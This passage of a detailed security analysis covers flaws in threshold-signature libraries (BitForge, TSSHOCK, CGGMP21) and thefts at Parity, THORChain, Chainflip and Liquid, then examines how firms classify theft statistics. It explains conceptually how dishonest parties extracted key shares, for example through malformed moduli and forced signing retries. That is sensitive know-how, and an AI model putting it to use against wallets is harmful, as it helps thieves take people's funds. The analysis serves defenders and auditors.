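Fireblocks competes with the vendors it criticised and said its own protocols were not affected. But its researchers opened their own accounts with ZenGo and BitGo and extracted those companies' key shares, after 256 signatures at ZenGo and one at BitGo. Before the fix, a thief with only the share on a ZenGo customer's phone could have obtained the server's share too.

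Blockworks' *Crypto wallets patch zero-day vulnerabilities to safeguard user funds* reported that Coinbase, Binance and ZenGo had fixed their products, and that Fireblocks had counted 16 affected providers and libraries. Fireblocks gave vendors 90 days before publishing, and none asked for more time.

The repair for GG18 and GG20 requires each party to prove that its modulus is the product of two primes and has no small factor. Both proofs already existed in CGGMP21, a successor protocol that Gennaro and Goldfeder had designed with Ran Canetti and others. Miggo's *GHSA-h24c-6p6p-m3vx* records that tss-lib adopted them. For Lindell17, Makriyannis and colleagues recommended a new proof that the half-finished signature is well formed, instead of relying on the rule that a wallet must stop signing after a failure. A wallet that locks itself after one failure is easy to sabotage, because an attacker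 can lock it for good by changing one bit of a message.

### How one affected network checked its keys

Threshold Network's *BitForge and TSShock* describes in unusual detail how a user of a flawed library responded. The network runs tBTC, a bitcoin bridge in which any 51 of 100 operators can sign, and its software was built on tss-lib. It learned of the flaw second-hand on 10 May 2023. By the next day it had stopped the routine signatures that showed its operators were online, and soon after it stopped creating wallets. Because tBTC did not yet allow withdrawals, the vulnerable code then no longer ran.

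A repair protects future keys, but an operator might already have used a bad modulus. The network had four wallets with 100 members each, so it tried to factor all 400 moduli. It first tested its software on 64 numbers made with one factor of about 100 bits, the hardest case it considered relevant. The software factored all of them, the slowest in just over five days. The network then ran the software on the 400 real moduli, using 400 processor cores for about a week, and found no small factors. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that no operator had planted one, and the network did not have to replace its wallets.

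The network hid the patch in an already planned release to avoid alerting attackers, and Trail of Bits reviewed it. While working on the patch, a developer also noticed and fixed a weakness in how tss-lib hashed lists of numbers. Two months later, Verichains reported the same weakness as part of TSSHOCK.

### TSSHOCK, 2023: forging the proof that protects the proof

After Golden Shoe, libraries required each party to prove that its numbers h₁ and h₂ were well formed. In each round of the proof, a random challenge bit decides which of two answers the prover must give, and a cheating prover can prepare for only one. Such a prover has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, but a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing 128 rounds.

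To save messages, the software takes the challenge bits from a hash of the prover's own earlier values. This lets a cheat try again in private as often as necessary, so the proof is safe only if the odds are hopeless. Verichains found three ways in which libraries had improved them:

- **Ambiguous hashing.** tss-lib joined the numbers in a list with a dollar sign before hashing them, so two different lists could produce the same hash. A cheat could see the challenge bits first and then regroup the values to suit them.
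- **Too few rounds.** Multichain had cut the rounds from 128 to 1, which was the flaw that let one of its nodes recover the whole key.
- **One large challenge.** Libraries from Axelar, ING Bank and ZenGo had replaced the many rounds with a single round and a 256-bit challenge. That is sound in some other proofs, but here a cheat who picks a small number e gets a suitable challenge about one time in e.

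With a forged proof, a dishonest party could again use numbers that made the other parties' range proofs leak. That party had to take part in creating or re-sharing the key and then in one or two signatures. In most libraries the attack caused no failures, so the other parties would not have noticed.

Kudelski Security had reported the ambiguous hashing in its 2019 audit of tss-lib, but rated it "Low". Binance's developers made a change that did not remove the ambiguity, and the flaw spread to projects that copied the code. Verichains demonstrated the attack on copies of THORChain and Threshold Network software. THORChain halted its network on 28 March 2023 after receiving the demonstration, and later refused to pay a reward, saying the weakness was already known. Verichains had an interest in that dispute, but THORChain had been holding about $180 million while, by its own account, knowing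 of the weakness. Threshold Network disputed the demonstration on its own software, which it said used an older release.

Recording the length of each number fixes the hashing flaw, because no two lists then produce the same bytes. All the members of a group have to update together, because old and new software compute different hashes. Restoring the full number of rounds removes the other two flaws. By the time Verichains published its findings, Binance's project, THORChain and Taurus had fixed their code. Axelar had not, and said that its network did not use this part of the library. Verichains could not reach the owner of ING's library, and ZenGo no longer maintained its own.

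### When any one party is enough

Idan Ofrat, a co-founder of Fireblocks, told Blockworks that BitForge reduced an MPC wallet to the protection of a single key. The protection can be even weaker, because a thief can choose which party to attack. The table uses the same illustrative 1% chance of compromising each party as the earlier calculations, and assumes that a thief who controls one party can take part in enough signatures for the attack to work.

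| Wallet | Chance of theft with a sound library | Chance if any one party can extract the key |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
| 2-of-5 | about 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 5-of-9 | about 1 in 82 million | 8.6% |
| 51-of-100 | practically zero | 63% |

With a flaw like this, every added party makes the wallet less safe, and raising the threshold does nothing. The assumed 1% chance is also too low for some bridges, which let anyone who puts up enough money join as an operator. Makriyannis and colleagues point out that an attacker might only need to buy a place.

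### Faults in the paper and faults in the code

Some of these faults were in the published protocol, and others arose when programmers departed from it. Makriyannis and colleagues write that such departures are the most common source of weaknesses, and that errors in well-established protocols are rare and usually only of theoretical interest. BitForge, which they found themselves, is an exception. *Security Analysis of BitForge Vulnerability in GG18/GG20 Protocol*, by Max on the blog of the custody-technology company Safeheron, explains that the company's library could be attacked because it had followed the papers strictly.

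Golden Shoe and two of the TSSHOCK flaws are clearly implementation errors. GitLab's *CVE-2023-26556* (2023) describes another, a timing leak in tss-lib and its copies. The time a calculation took depended on the secret, so someone who could measure it precisely might recover the key. Changing the protocol would not have fixed this leak. Lindell17 is harder to classify. Vendors broke a written rule, but every implementation examined broke it, so the rule was a poor safeguard, and the recommended fix was to change the protocol.

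An auditor who compares code with the paper should notice that 128 rounds have become one, but would approve every line of Safeheron's code, because the fault is in the paper. Finding that kind of fault requires questioning the protocol itself. Even a correct finding can fail to help. In 2019 the auditor found the weakness but not the attack it allowed, and rated it "Low", so the developers treated it as minor.

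### The successor protocols

Threshold Network recommended CGGMP21 to projects that still needed threshold ECDSA. *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* (Varlakov, November 2025) disclosed that the protocol's 2021 paper had left out a step in checking one of its proofs. Varlakov works at Dfns, a wallet company that publishes a library for the protocol, and he credited researchers at Fireblocks with reporting the flaw. According to RustSec, which publishes security advisories for Rust software, a single malicious signer could use the flaw to reconstruct the full key.

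The protocol's security proof was correct, but it relied on the unstated assumption that the parties performed the missing step. Dfns implemented the protocol as the paper described it, without that step. Later editions of the paper include the step. Dfns also added checks that the paper does not require, in case other assumptions had gone unstated.

The incomplete check was part of the proof that N is the product of two suitable primes, which is one of the two proofs tss-lib had borrowed from CGGMP21 to repair BitForge. The 2025 advisories concern the Dfns library, so any other project that copied the check from the 2021 text needs to make sure its own version is complete.

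Dfns also disclosed a way to forge signatures without learning the key. To sign faster, parties can compute most of a signature in advance and store the result as a presignature. Some systems also use raw signing, in which the parties see only the hash of a payload. An attacker who knows the public part of a presignature can request a signature on a specially chosen hash and convert that signature into a valid one on a different payload. The signers never see that payload, so this is another risk of blind signing. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66017* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10.

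Varlakov writes that this flaw can't be fixed without turning the protocol into a different one. Dfns instead changed its library to prevent programmers from combining the two features. Parties that run the full signing procedure each time are not exposed. Varlakov says that more than 99% of Dfns customers used another protocol, KU23, and that the company had already patched the rest.

Other designers have avoided Paillier encryption. DKLS protocols instead multiply secrets using oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two messages without the sender learning which. BitForge does not apply to these protocols because they don't need a Paillier modulus, but they have other flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-7f6p-phw2-8253* (2024) records that researchers at Coinbase found two in a library by Taurus. mpcsec describes another, found by Trail of Bits, in which whether a safety check passed depended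 on the other party's secret, so a cheating party learned a few bits each time. The Lindell17 wallets had the same kind of leak.

The most recent finding is milder. Segev (2026), in *On the Statistical vs. Computational Security of the DKLs23 Multiparty ECDSA Protocol*, examined a newer version whose designers had claimed it would withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. He showed that such an attacker could make honest parties produce different valid signatures on the same message. He also proved that the protocol is safe against attackers with realistic computing power, assuming that ECDSA itself is, and proposed a small repair in which each party sends one extra value. Segev is affiliated with both Coinbase and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

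Some projects want to leave threshold ECDSA. Threshold Network has planned since 2023 to move tBTC to Schnorr signatures, whose formula doesn't multiply secrets together. Its October 2026 recap still listed the move among its fourth-quarter plans.

### NIST's attempt at a common reference

The US standards institute NIST published its first report on threshold schemes in 2019 and its final call for designs in January 2026. According to *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandao, 2025), designers must prove that their scheme is secure against active attackers, who may send false messages rather than only listen. They must also give technical arguments, but need not prove, that it withstands an attacker who chooses which parties to corrupt while the protocol is running. BitGo's protocol would have failed the requirement about active attackers.

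Each team must also submit a technical specification, an open-source reference implementation and a report on experiments. A tested implementation from the designers would give vendors something better to copy than pseudocode or an abandoned library. Requiring a proof would not by itself have caught the flaw in CGGMP21, which already had a proof. To catch such a flaw, reviewers would have to compare the proof, the specification and the code with each other.

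NIST held three rounds of preview talks between January and October 2026. At least seven teams proposed a form of threshold ECDSA, including the designers of DKLS and the team at Dfns, whose entry is called KU. By late November NIST had not confirmed a deadline for the full submissions, so a custodian choosing a library had no NIST-reviewed design to follow.

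## Parity, THORChain and Chainflip: losses through the software that enforces the quorum

Researchers reported most of those library flaws before anyone lost money, but other faults in quorum software caused losses. Two faults in Parity Technologies' multisig contract cost users about 153,000 ether in July 2017 and another 513,774 that November. In May 2026 one dishonest participant rebuilt the key to a vault at THORChain, a network for exchanging assets between blockchains. In November 2026 thieves produced valid signatures for the vaults of Chainflip, a similar exchange where 100 of 150 participants had to sign.

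### Parity's shared library

Each Parity wallet contained little code of its own and passed most instructions by delegate call to one shared library contract, much as a Safe proxy does.

The library function `initWallet` recorded a wallet's owners and threshold. Parity intended it to run once, when a customer created the wallet, but nothing stopped a stranger from calling it later. On 19 July 2017 a thief did this to three wallets. The first transaction to each wallet made the thief its only owner. The second ordered a payment, which the wallet made because the thief, as owner, had approved it. The thief took about $30 million. Volunteers used the same fault to empty other vulnerable wallets before the thief could, and later returned the money.

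Parity released a corrected library the next day, in which the set-up function would not run on a wallet that already had owners. But the library was itself a contract with its own storage, and nobody had set it up, so it had no owners. On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the set-up function on the library, became its owner and then called the function that deletes a contract. The user said it was an accident. Parity counted 587 wallets that relied on the deleted code, holding 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million. The wallets' owners still had their keys but could not move the ether, because the code for making payments was gone.

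Someone had suggested in August that Parity run the set-up function on the library automatically. Parity saw the change as a convenience and left it for a later update, much as developers treated the auditor's "Low" finding in tss-lib.

The wallets had the library's address fixed in their code, so the owners could not switch to a replacement even if they all agreed. Bybit's wallet kept the equivalent address in storage, where the thieves overwrote it. Making the address changeable lets owners repair a wallet but also gives thieves a way to take it over. A 2018 proposal to restore the library by changing Ethereum's rules failed to win enough support.

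### THORChain: one validator rebuilds a key

THORChain kept deposits in five vaults. Each vault had an MPC key whose shares were split among a group of validators, and about two-thirds of the group had to sign. Anyone could become a validator by posting a bond in RUNE, the network's token, and the network could reduce the bond as a penalty.

On 15 May 2026 an attacker stole about $10.7 million from one THORChain vault. THORChain reported that a new validator with about 635,000 RUNE in bonds had joined two days earlier, and that the network had assigned it to the vault at random. Investigators used public ledgers to link the validator to the Ethereum addresses that received the money. In a second report, in July, THORChain wrote that the validator had deliberately failed a step of the signing process 864 times, learning a little about the other members' shares each time, until it had enough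 to sign alone.

The vault ran the GG20 protocol on version 0.1.6 of THORChain's copy of tss-lib. The attacker combined three faults in it, which THORChain's security team described in August:

- **An incomplete check of the modulus.** The software rejected factors below 1,000, but did not make sure that there were only two. The attacker's modulus had 17 primes just above 65,536 and one very large one, which allowed the remainder attack known from BitForge.
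- **A range proof that tied itself to nothing.** The proof should have exposed the attacker's oversized numbers. One value linked it to the encrypted number, and the software let the attacker set that value to 1, which removed the link.
- **A mask that leaked.** Honest members hid their answers behind a random mask, but a second proof hid the mask itself behind a number that was too small. The attacker could work out the mask and subtract it.

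Each deliberate failure made the group try to sign again, which gave the attacker another answer from the same members. THORChain estimated that about 16 signings were enough to extract one member's share.

This is a first-hand account from an organisation with a reason to make the attack look sophisticated, but parts of it can be checked. THORChain published the modulus and its 18 factors, and anyone can multiply the factors to check that they give the modulus. Software that correctly picks two primes would not produce such a number by accident. The other members received the modulus when they created the key, so they could contradict THORChain if it had published a different one. THORChain's team also reproduced the attack, although this took two cryptographers working around the clock with advanced AI models, and they already had the compromised shares.

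THORChain called the combination a zero-day because no advisory had described it, which is fair in that limited sense. It had checked BitForge and TSSHOCK in late 2025 and decided that neither applied to its version. With the first fault alone, the attacker had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning one remainder in each signing, so learning sixteen would have taken about 2.1 million attempts. The attacker made 864 attempts in two and a half days. At that pace, 2.1 million would have taken about 17 years, and the network normally replaced the key every three days.

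The original tss-lib had fixed two of the faults in August 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain says that fixing any one of the three would have broken the attack, but it had not adopted the fixes because it knew of no practical attack and was preparing to move to a DKLS protocol. Peterson (2026) warned four days after the theft that other projects were running the same code.

THORChain also had two automatic checks, but neither prevented the theft. In the first, validators simulate each outgoing payment and refuse to sign any that would leave a vault short. This check never ran on the theft because the attacker no longer needed the validators' signatures. The second compares each vault's recorded and actual balances, and it detected the shortage within minutes, after the money had gone.

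Counting failed signings per validator could have exposed the attack earlier. The network gave the attacker a small penalty for each failure, but nobody monitored the total. THORChain is now adding that monitoring. It had also suspended its reward programme for reported bugs on 31 March, six weeks before the theft, because poor AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its security team's time.

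### Chainflip: 100 signers and a key that changed every three days

*Chainflip* (Wang and Bachman, 2024), a security assessment, quotes the exchange's description of its vaults as "fully distributed and permissionless". The vaults used FROST, a threshold protocol for Schnorr signatures, which avoids the Paillier arithmetic that failed at THORChain.

At 06:41 UTC on 21 November 2026, 122.86 bitcoin left Chainflip's Bitcoin vault. About half an hour later, thieves took $4.86 million in ether and stablecoins from its Ethereum vault. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that Chainflip had last changed the key about two and a half days earlier.

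The Ethereum withdrawal carried a valid signature, but its serial number had 39 digits. Chainflip numbers its withdrawals in order and had reached about 315,000. The data firm Bitquery found no other break in the sequence among 299,677 signatures since 2023. The break suggests that the thieves made the signature outside Chainflip's system, whereas the Binance thieves had the exchange's own service sign for them.

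Chainflip first said only that it had found and fixed the way the key was exposed. On 23 November it published an explanation, summarised in Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor*. The attacker registered a validator account with the minimum stake. The account never became one of the 150 active validators, but registration alone let it connect to their computers. Chainflip suspects that a flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run code on those computers and read the key shares stored there. Some of these steps are still unconfirmed.

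If this is right, the attacker copied at least 100 shares by exploiting one flaw in software that every validator ran, without having to find a separate way into each validator. The attacker registered the account on 20 November, the day before the theft, according to Coin Insider's *Chainflip Confirms Vault Theft Estimated at $12 Million, Offers 10% Recovery Bounty*. Changing the key every three days protects against a thief who gathers shares slowly, but this one apparently needed only a day or so.

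Changing the key after the theft also did not protect all the money. Bitquery found that the key changed about an hour and 45 minutes after the Ethereum withdrawal. At 11:24 UTC, about 10.5 bitcoin left an older vault address. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) interpreted this as Chainflip moving its own funds to safety, because the company had not listed the sum as stolen. But the report of 23 November listed a second bitcoin theft, which brought the total to 133.34 bitcoin and the loss to about $12.6 million. The increase matches that transfer. A new key protects only money that has moved to an address it controls, so anyone with the old shares could still empty the old address.

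Chainflip's monitoring produced a warning after the first bitcoin theft, but nothing escalated it automatically. An immediate key change might have saved the Ethereum vault, which the thieves emptied about 30 minutes later.

### What a high threshold guarantees when everyone runs the same code

A 100-of-150 rule prevents 99 dishonest or compromised validators from signing, provided that the software enforces it. It gives very little protection against a fault that all 150 share. Suppose an attacker has found a flaw that gives access to each validator's computer with the same independent probability, which is below 100% because some computers are offline or have stricter settings.

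| Chance that the flaw opens a given computer | Chance of collecting 100 of 150 shares |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 37,000 |
| 60% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | over 99.9% |

Adding validators does not help if they run the same software. With 1,500 validators and a threshold of 1,000, the 84% in the third row rises to 99.8%.

The theft from Liquid, a bitcoin network built largely by the company Blockstream, shows that a shared fault can defeat a quorum even when every key stays secret. On 6 September 2026, about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, left its reserves, which required signatures from 11 of 15 members. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* found exactly 11 valid signatures on every part of the withdrawal. The members' software had accepted a claim based on tokens that should never have existed. Narula (2026), in *Liquid hack*, traced this to a collision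 in a cache, a store of earlier results that software reuses. She argued that a federation of 10,000 or 100,000 members would have been just as vulnerable, and that formally proving the cryptographic code correct would not have caught the bug, which was in the system around that code.

A bitcoin developer quoted by Protos said that the node run by mempool.space, a member of the federation, rejected the block containing the withdrawal, while Blockstream's accepted it. One rejection was not enough to stop the withdrawal, because blocking an 11-of-15 quorum takes five members.

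By the same arithmetic, if 51 of Chainflip's validators had used a different networking library, a flaw in the original would have exposed at most 99 shares, too few to sign. Somebody would have to write and maintain a second library that can exchange messages with the first. Mixing software also makes lockout easier, because an attacker who can crash the 51 computers leaves only 99 validators to sign. THORChain is considering a stricter form, in which each vault would need two signatures from keys protected by different cryptography.

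Open membership adds another problem, because an attacker can try to buy a quorum. Bonds are supposed to make this expensive. In an 18-member THORChain vault with a threshold of 12, an attacker without a software flaw would have had to post 12 bonds, and the network would have had to assign all 12 validators to the same vault by chance. The three faults reduced this to one bond. THORChain puts the cost of a validator at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the theft brought in more than ten times the money at risk. At Chainflip the minimum stake was enough, because the attacker only had to connect to the validators, not become one.

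A single paying member may also be able to lock everyone out of the group's funds. In 2023, a security firm reviewing Chainflip's code found a flaw that affected a number of threshold-signature implementations. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) explains that one participant could secretly raise the threshold while the group was creating its key, which could make the group's later signatures invalid. Money sent to such a key could get stuck, like the ether in Parity's wallets.

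THORChain is considering a minimum age for the accounts behind new validators, and smaller vaults for those validators at first. Either rule would give the network more time to notice a dishonest member. But Chainflip's attacker never became an active validator, so a waiting period would help Chainflip only if it also covered the right to connect.

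## What the thefts have in common, and their share of all losses

Harmony required two approvals and Chainflip a hundred, but neither number reflects how hard the theft was. The table compares the thefts by date and counts a breach as separate only if the thief needed a new way in.

| Theft and loss | Stated threshold | Separate breaches needed | Did a key leave its holder? | Who could have seen the true payload? | Time to detection, where known | Recovered or frozen, where known |
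|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 2017 ($180m) | Set by each wallet's owners | None | No | No signers took part | – | None of the $150m locked in November |
| Ronin, 2022 ($622m) | 5 of 9 | 1 company | Yes, four or five | Nobody checked; the two ledgers disagreed | 6 days | About 6% |
| Harmony, 2022 ($100m) | 2 of 5 | 2 servers under one operator | Yes, by Harmony's account | Nobody checked; the two ledgers disagreed | Up to 14 hours | – |
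| Multichain, 2023 ($126m) | Unclear; at least 21 shares | 1 cloud account | Unknown | – | – | $63m frozen |
| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 ($305m) | Not disclosed | 1 vendor employee's session | No sign of it | Unclear | Same day | – |
| WazirX, 2024 ($230m) | 4 of 6 | The vendor, or 3 computers | No | The vendor's signing system | Same day | – |
| Radiant, 2024 ($50m) | 3 of 11 | 1 shared file, which infected 3 computers | No, by Radiant's account | Any signer with a clean computer | 5 weeks for the malware | – |
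| Bybit, 2025 ($1.46b) | 3 of 6 | 1 supplier's laptop | No | Any signer, by comparing hashes | Same day | About 5% |
| Drift, April 2026 ($285m) | 2 of 5 | 2 council members | No sign of it | Either member, on a clean device | Under 2.5 hours | About 3% |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 ($292m) | 1 verifier | 1 developer's login | No sign of it | Nobody; the payload matched false data | Within a day | – |
| THORChain, May 2026 ($10.7m) | About two-thirds of a vault's members | 1 paid validator | Yes, rebuilt from shares | Nobody; the thief signed alone | Minutes | – |
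| Liquid, September 2026 ($320m) | 11 of 15 | 1 software bug | No | A member running different software | – | – |
| Binance, October 2026 ($6.34b) | Not disclosed | 2 deceived engineers | No sign of it | The signing service | About 15 minutes | 45% |
| Chainflip, November 2026 ($12.6m) | 100 of 150 | 1 flaw in shared software | Yes, by Chainflip's account | Nobody; the thieves signed elsewhere | After the first transfer | – |

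In ten of the fourteen rows, the thief had to break in at only one point or did not have to break in. In nine, nobody has shown that a key was taken or copied from its holder. Those nine account for about $9.5 billion of the $10.3 billion lost. If Binance is left out, they account for 78% of the remaining losses.

Most of the later victims noticed within a day, but the thieves usually needed only minutes. The tracing company Global Ledger studied 255 thefts from 2025 for its *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) and found that in about 76% of them the thieves had moved the money before anyone reported the theft publicly. The fastest moved it in two seconds. Victims got back about 7% of the money, so the small recoveries at Ronin, Bybit and Drift are typical, and Binance, with its frozen stablecoins, was the exception.

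### Three causes, and the cases that fit two of them

The thefts fall into three groups according to what defeated the threshold.

| Cause | Cases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One intruder could reach enough keys or shares | Ronin, Harmony, Multichain | $0.85b |
| Signers or services approved a false request | DMM Bitcoin, WazirX, Radiant, Bybit, Drift, KelpDAO, Binance | $8.96b |
| The code that enforced the rule was faulty | Parity, THORChain, Liquid, Chainflip | $0.52b |

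Six cases also fit a second group:

- **Ronin.** The intruder reached four keys through Sky Mavis, but the fifth signature probably came from a validator that signed a false request.
- **WazirX.** The signers approved the wrong transaction, but the vendor's check of approved addresses was also faulty enforcement, because it did not read the payload.
- **KelpDAO.** The verifier's servers approved a false message because one developer's login opened both of the data nodes they relied on.
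- **THORChain and Chainflip.** Faulty code put enough shares within one attacker's reach.
- **Liquid.** A software bug led honest members to approve a withdrawal that should have failed.

The second group has the largest total however these cases are classified, but only because it contains Binance and Bybit. Without those two, its total falls to about $1.16 billion, and moving KelpDAO to the first group would then put that group ahead, $1.14 billion to $0.87 billion. With so few cases, one reclassification can reverse the ranking. Published statistics about all cryptocurrency theft have the same problem.

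### What DefiLlama's percentages measure

Security firms and journalists often say that compromised private keys cause more losses than anything else. A widely repeated version of this claim comes from DefiLlama, a website that tracks cryptocurrency data. In April 2026, iProUP's *Hackers robaron u$s17 mil millones en cripto en la última década* (2026) reported that DefiLlama had counted more than $17 billion stolen in 518 incidents over a decade. It gave 22.3% for keys obtained by brute force (systematic guessing), 18.2% for keys obtained by unknown means, and 10% for phishing aimed at multisig wallets.

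The Argentine outlet described these as shares of attacks. If so, thieves would have guessed keys in about 116 incidents and phished multisig signers in about 52. The Swarm's *Where the reported $20.2B comes from*, an anonymous list of 1,255 thefts up to September 2026, appears to use DefiLlama's categories. It lists only nine cases of weakly generated keys and five of signer phishing.

The percentages are consistent with shares of value lost. Ten percent of $17 billion is $1.7 billion, and the list's entries for Bybit, WazirX and Radiant total $1.68 billion. Likewise, 22.3% is about $3.8 billion, of which the 2020 theft from the bitcoin mining pool LuBian accounts for $3.5 billion. Antipov (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, also described DefiLlama's combined figure for private keys as about 40% of the damage.

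If LuBian is left out, the share for private keys drops from about 40% to 25%. *Biggest Crypto Hacks of All Time* (Khalil, 2026) lists the case separately from confirmed thefts, because nobody confirmed it at the time and later US court filings make it less clear who owned the bitcoin. The analytics firm Arkham found that LuBian seemed to have created its keys with an algorithm open to brute force, which would have let the thief work them out without entering anyone's systems.

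DefiLlama had already filed Bybit under phishing, so its 40% did not depend on calling that theft a key compromise. Chainalysis's best-known figure did.

### Chainalysis and the 88%

Chainalysis, quoted in Asia Times, wrote that private-key compromises at centralised services, such as exchanges, accounted for 88% of losses in the first quarter of 2025. For that figure to be right, the firm must have counted Bybit's loss of about $1.5 billion that quarter as a private-key compromise at a centralised service. If Bybit's loss were part of the other 12%, the quarter's losses would have been about $12.5 billion, more than three times the $3.4 billion that Chainalysis counted for the whole year, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*.

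Nobody copied a key from Bybit, so Chainalysis may have meant "compromise" to include a thief gaining use of a key's signing power. That definition is reasonable, but most readers will assume a different one. CryptoPotato's *North Korea Stole Over $2B in Crypto in 2025* gave the 88% a different meaning, as the share taken from centralised platforms by any method.

Chainalysis attributed about 44% of the value stolen in 2024 to attacks on private keys, according to iProUP. That share again depends on how the firm classified a few cases. DMM Bitcoin and WazirX together lost about $540 million, almost a third of The Swarm's total for that year, and the best evidence in both cases points to deceived signers or altered requests.

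### Five counts of the same few months

The first half of 2026 is a better test because several firms counted its losses separately. Blockaid counted $1.1 billion stolen in 212 incidents. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid attributed about $790 million of this to the misuse of privileged keys, while faults in code accounted for nearly four in five incidents. Other firms used different categories.

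| Firm | Period in 2026 | Category closest to key theft | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockaid | First half | Privileged-key misuse | 74% |
| CertiK | First half | Wallet compromise | 34% |
| Beosin | First half | Private-key leakage | 7% |
| Hacken | Second quarter | Access control and operations | 88% |
| DefiLlama | Second quarter | Private-key theft | 5.7% |

The last two rows cover the same three months and have similar totals. In Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026), access control and operations account for $674.9 million of the $763.9 million in losses. Blockchain News (2026) reported that DefiLlama attributed 5.66% of the quarter's losses to private-key theft, 37% to compromised administrator accounts and over 38% to the KelpDAO theft.

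KelpDAO and Drift, which together lost $577 million, explain most of the gap. Investigators found no stolen key at either. Blockaid's category covered compromised credentials, private keys, signing and bridge infrastructure, and backend systems (Unchained, 2026). Removing KelpDAO and Drift from that category but keeping them in the total lowers its share from 74% to about 20%. Some of the category's remaining $212 million may also have involved misuse instead of theft.

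The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) still calls the Drift theft "a privileged key compromise". Although KelpDAO's verifier used several keys, the security firm Runtime Verification (2026) wrote that a single key protected its $292 million.

Two of the counts are internally inconsistent. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) names KelpDAO and Drift as the main drivers of the $444.5 million lost to wallet compromise, but its figures for the two add up to $576 million, so at least one must belong mostly or entirely to another category. Beosin (2026) lists $630 million lost to social engineering, $713 million to vulnerable contracts and $99.4 million to leaked keys. These add up to $1.44 billion, more than its total of $1.39 billion, so Beosin probably counted some thefts twice.

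Double counting is hard to avoid because the categories describe different aspects of a theft. "Phishing" describes how the thief got in, "private-key compromise" what the thief obtained, and "bridge exploit" the victim, so one theft can be all three. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Lost $3.63B to Exploits Since 2025* (2026) reports that CoinGecko, another data site, found infrastructure and supply-chain failures to be the largest category from January 2025 to July 2026, at more than $1.8 billion of the $3.63 billion lost, and gave Bybit and KelpDAO as examples. Different counts have therefore classed the Bybit theft under private keys, phishing or infrastructure.

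TRM Labs sorts thefts by culprit, so its figures do not help to decide between causes. Clapp's *DeFi's security crisis* (2026) reports that, by TRM's count, two North Korean attacks, again KelpDAO and Drift, made up 3% of incidents in 2026 up to 30 April and 76% of the value stolen.

The firms agree much more closely on the share of incidents caused by faults in code, which was 204 of 344 for CertiK, 44 of 67 for Hacken and nearly four out of five for Blockaid. But these thefts were usually small. They made up about 11% of the quarter's losses according to Hacken, and about 12% of the half-year's according to CertiK.

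### Counting Bybit and Binance as deception and misuse

DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* labels the Binance theft "Key Leaked via Infrastructure", but its description of the theft includes no evidence that a wallet key leaked. The evidence instead suggests misuse of the exchange's signing service.

The Swarm's list ends before the Binance theft. Its category for compromised keys covers 151 of 1,255 incidents (12%) and $8.6 billion of the $20.2 billion total (43%). Adding Binance at DefiLlama's figure of $6.36 billion raises the total to $26.6 billion. The share for compromised keys then depends on how the two largest thefts are classified.

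| How the thefts are counted | Compromised keys | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit and Binance both as key theft | $16.4b | 62% |
| Binance as key theft, Bybit as deception | $15.0b | 56% |
| Bybit as deception, Binance as misuse of a signing service | $8.6b | 32% |
| The same, leaving out LuBian altogether | $5.1b | 22% |

In the third row, compromised keys are no longer the largest cause. The list has $3.1 billion under social engineering, including Bybit. Adding Binance brings this to about $9.5 billion, against $8.6 billion for keys. The lead is small, and the line between the groups is unclear, since a phished employee may have handed over a key. Without LuBian, however, deception and misuse lead by almost two to one.

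Even the $8.6 billion may include some misuse. The list attributes $2.7 billion, across 56 thefts, to stolen hot-wallet keys. As at Binance, no one can tell from the ledger alone whether a thief copied a key or misused the software that held it, so for many of these thefts the label may be only an outsider's guess. Another subcategory, validator keys, includes about $850 million from Ronin, Harmony and Multichain, where the main failure was that one party could reach the keys.

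The claim that thieves take the most money by obtaining copies of keys is therefore doubtful. It is true for the years before 2025 if LuBian is counted, but false once Bybit and Binance are classified according to the evidence. Nearly all the counts support a broader claim, that thieves take more by getting control over who or what can authorise a transfer than by exploiting faults in contract code. Beosin's count is the exception, and its categories overlap.

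### One theft can change a year

By 27 October 2026, two days before the Binance theft, DefiLlama had recorded $2.37 billion in losses for the year from 312 incidents. Three weeks later, the year's total was $8.80 billion from 351 incidents, and the Binance theft made up 72% of it. Whichever cause that theft is classified under therefore accounts for at least 72% of the year's losses. The theft also raised DefiLlama's total for all years, previously $21.2 billion, by 30%.

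The Bybit theft had nearly the same effect on 2025. The security company Immunefi calculated that the theft made up 44% of that year's losses, as Coinlive reported. Fortune (2025) cites Chainalysis's finding that three thefts accounted for more than two-thirds of the money stolen.

Comparisons between years are just as sensitive to single large thefts. CertiK found that losses in the first half of 2026 were 47% lower than a year earlier, but 28% higher if Bybit is removed from the 2025 figure. It concluded that security had deteriorated, but the 28% figure excludes the largest theft from only one of the two periods. Without the largest theft in each, Bybit in 2025 and KelpDAO in 2026, losses were about $1.02 billion in both periods, so underlying losses barely changed.

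The average loss per incident in CertiK's data was $3.8 million, but the median was $138,703, so the average does not describe a typical theft. A yearly total depends mostly on whether thieves succeeded against one or two of the largest holders, which is a reason to study those cases individually rather than infer a trend from their share of losses.

### Attacks that a quorum stopped

All these databases collect thefts that somebody noticed and made public, so they usually omit attacks that a threshold defeated. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026), for example, compares 23,818 public audit findings with 218 documented exploits that cost about $7.76 billion. Beosin states that its count leaves out minor phishing and undisclosed internal theft.

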